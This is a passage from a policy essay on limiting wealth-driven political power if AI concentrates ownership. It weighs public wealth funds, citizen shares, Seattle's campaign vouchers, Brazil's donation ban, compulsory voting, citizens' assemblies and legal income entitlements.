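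Ownership can also be harder to take away than government benefits. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them. But if the government took someone's shares, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation. The same protection would make it difficult to transfer shares from today's owners.

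Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a transfer in a June 2026 bill that would spend the money on dividends, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The bill would require large AI companies to give half their equity to a public fund run by a seven-member commission. A congressional research report warned that shareholders could challenge the bill as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The proposals that accompany OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) are less drastic. They include a public wealth fund, but Tech Policy Press criticises its mechanisms as vague.

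These arrangements differ in how secure the income is and in who controls the companies.

| Arrangement | Who could stop the payments | Who gains a say over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income from taxes | A majority of legislators | Nobody |
| Alaska's dividend | The legislature or the governor | Nobody |
| Sanders's fund | A later Congress | The federal government |
| Personal shares with votes | Courts would probably protect them as property | Citizens, if they vote together |

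The Sanders bill would give the government votes and seats on company boards. A president who controlled the commission might use them to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but also to influence its assistant's answers about the opposition. Private owners would have less power, but the government would resemble an oil state that also controlled the AI. Non-voting shares would limit that control but would leave the existing owners in charge.

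Public owners can also become reluctant to act against the interests of companies they own. Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, runs its oil fund at arm's length from ministers and has ethical rules for the fund's investments. In November 2025 its parliament paused the process for excluding companies under these rules, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the rules might force the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings. A government that relied on AI shares to pay its citizens' incomes would find it even harder to approve a rule that lowered the value of those shares.

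Giving shares directly to citizens would avoid some of these problems, but only if people kept them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, which helped a small group of buyers take control of large firms. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate basic capital. Even then, hundreds of millions of small shareholders would need an organisation to cast their votes together, and whoever ran it would have a great deal of power.

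### Limiting what money can buy

Campaign finance reforms can restrict large donors or give everyone else money to donate. Seattle does both through its *democracy vouchers*, which voters approved in 2015. The city sends each eligible resident four $25 vouchers, which they can give to candidates who accept limits on private donations and spending. A property tax of about $3 million a year pays for the programme.

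Griffith and Noonen (2022), in *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding*, compared Seattle's elections with those of other cities before and after Seattle introduced campaign donation vouchers. They estimate that the vouchers raised the number of donors by 350%, total donations by 53% and the number of candidates by 86%, and made incumbents much less likely to win. The vouchers mostly added small donations and did not clearly reduce private ones. Griffith and Noonen did not measure whether the council's policies moved closer to what poorer residents wanted.

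Vouchers also don't stop outside groups from spending. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million, half the voucher programme's annual funding, to a business committee active in Seattle's council elections. Most of the candidates the committee backed lost, and some of the winners had criticised the donation in their campaigns.

Fewer than one in ten eligible Seattle residents have used their vouchers in any election. If the United States sent $100 in vouchers to each of about 240 million eligible voters and 8% used them, candidates would receive $1.9 billion, about 12% of the $16 billion raised for the 2026 elections. The money would help candidates without rich friends to run, but it wouldn't match an owner prepared to spend billions.

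Brazil went further in 2015, when its supreme court ruled company donations unconstitutional during a huge corruption scandal involving construction firms and the state oil company. The evidence that these donations bought favours is better in Brazil than in the United States. *The Spoils of Victory* (Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson, 2014) found that public works firms that donated to winning congressional candidates from the ruling party received extra contracts worth at least 14 times their donations.

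Rich people could still influence politics after the ban because individuals could give up to 10% of their previous year's income. Someone who had earned 100 million reais could give 10 million. Congress also created a public campaign fund, which grew from 1.7 billion reais in 2018 to nearly 5 billion in 2022. Party leaders largely decide which candidates get this money, so the leaders gained some of the power that donors lost.

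Brazil capped spending in its 2016 mayoral elections. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) compared towns that happened to get stricter caps under the formula with towns that got looser ones. Stricter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average. They also made incumbents less likely to be reelected, which counters, at least in this case, the common objection that spending limits protect incumbents. But the study found no significant short-term improvement in policy outcomes such as education and health. Reducing the advantage of rich candidates may therefore be easier than changing what governments do.

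In the United States, the Constitution's protection of free speech rules out many such limits. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the government may limit donations to candidates but not how much people spend independently. In 1981 it also struck down a limit on donations to ballot measure campaigns. Such a limit could not have stopped the billionaires' campaign in California.

The free speech objection has some force even for people who dislike the court's decisions. A government that decides how much its critics may spend can use that power to protect itself, and a small group may need one rich supporter to make an unpopular idea known. Vouchers largely avoid this problem because they don't restrict anyone's speech, although taxpayers may end up funding candidates they detest.

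Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court, but Persson and Sundell found no significant link between such rules and how equally European governments treated rich and poor. Bell and Korinek also suggest closing the "revolving door" between government and industry. A multi-year ban on lobbying by former officials would target the personal connections that companies pay for. Companies could still hire them as advisers who never formally lobby, so the definition of lobbying would matter as much as the length of the ban.

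### Power that doesn't depend on work

Compulsory voting makes it riskier for politicians to ignore people who are poor or out of work. Fowler (2013), in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, compared Australian states that adopted it at different times and found that it raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 points. After Australia adopted it, national spending on pensions also grew relative to that in other rich countries.

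Compulsory voting had less encouraging results in Austria. Hoffman, León and Lombardi (2017), in *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, found that it raised turnout by about 10 percentage points but had no detectable effect on spending or on which parties won. Turnout was already high, so the additional voters may have wanted much the same as everyone else. Compulsory voting probably helps most where many poor people don't vote, as in the United States.

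*Citizens' assemblies* are groups of ordinary people chosen by lottery to study a question and recommend an answer. Members don't need campaign money, so donors can't choose them or threaten to fund their opponents. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended much wider access to abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for decades. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban.

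France ran an assembly of 150 people on climate policy in 2019 and 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but he rejected some, and the government and parliament weakened many others. An assembly has power of its own only if the law requires a referendum or a binding vote on its recommendations. Owners of AI could also try to influence an assembly's members through the experts who address them or the AI assistants the members use.

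Constitutional entitlements can help people with almost no economic leverage. New York's constitution requires the state to provide for the needy. Lawyers for homeless men used this clause to sue the state and the city, which agreed in 1981 to shelter every homeless man who qualified. Later cases extended the right to women and families. In 2023 the city was housing more than 100,000 people, many of them newly arrived migrants who couldn't vote. It then asked a court to loosen the rule, and a 2024 settlement allowed stricter time limits for adult migrants. The right was weaker than its supporters had hoped, but the city couldn't simply abolish it.

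A legal entitlement might require the government to pay every resident a fixed share of national income and let anyone sue if it didn't. The entitlement would have to define income broadly enough to include the profits that AI companies kept. Enforcing it would depend on judges whom politicians couldn't easily replace and on officials who obeyed the judges' rulings.

### Passing reforms before they become impossible

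All these reforms must pass through the political system they are meant to correct. If wealth already distorts that system, the rich will fight hardest against the measures that would most reduce their influence.

Delay could make reform less likely to pass. Suppose a reform has a 30% chance of passing at each election, and so a 97% chance of passing within ten elections. If owners' growing influence cuts the 30% chance by a third after each election, the chance of passing within ten falls to 63%. If campaigners also wait until the third election to try, it falls to 33%.

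An early attempt to tax wealth can backfire. Proposition 42 exists because a union tried to tax billionaires, and any future campaign for a wealth tax in California has to overcome it. In June 2026 the union offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, but Governor Newsom's office still considered the tax flawed and the talks failed. A compromise then might have left the state with a small wealth tax and no constitutional ban. The union plans to try again in 2028, according to Hwang, but the political scientist Wesley Hussey told the Associated Press that such a favourable electorate was unlikely to return soon.

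The California result also complicates the case for entrenching rights in a constitution. Billionaires protected their assets with the same method that reformers might use to protect a basic income. Entrenchment makes the existing distribution of power last longer, so it favours whichever group entrenches its interests first.

Some reforms have succeeded by avoiding the legislature. Seattle's vouchers came from a ballot initiative, and Brazil's ban came from a court. But rich campaigners can use ballot initiatives too, as they did in California, and the US Supreme Court has mostly protected political spending.

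Legislatures could also pass a law now that takes effect only if AI transforms the economy. For example, a higher tax on capital could start if labour's share of national income fell below 40%. Owners who expect AI's effects to be modest would expect to lose little by accepting it, and those who expect enormous fortunes might prefer a predictable tax to later confiscation. But owners could agree to the law today and, once they are much richer, persuade the legislature to repeal it before the tax begins. Putting the trigger in a constitution would make repeal harder, but it would also make a badly designed threshold harder to fix.
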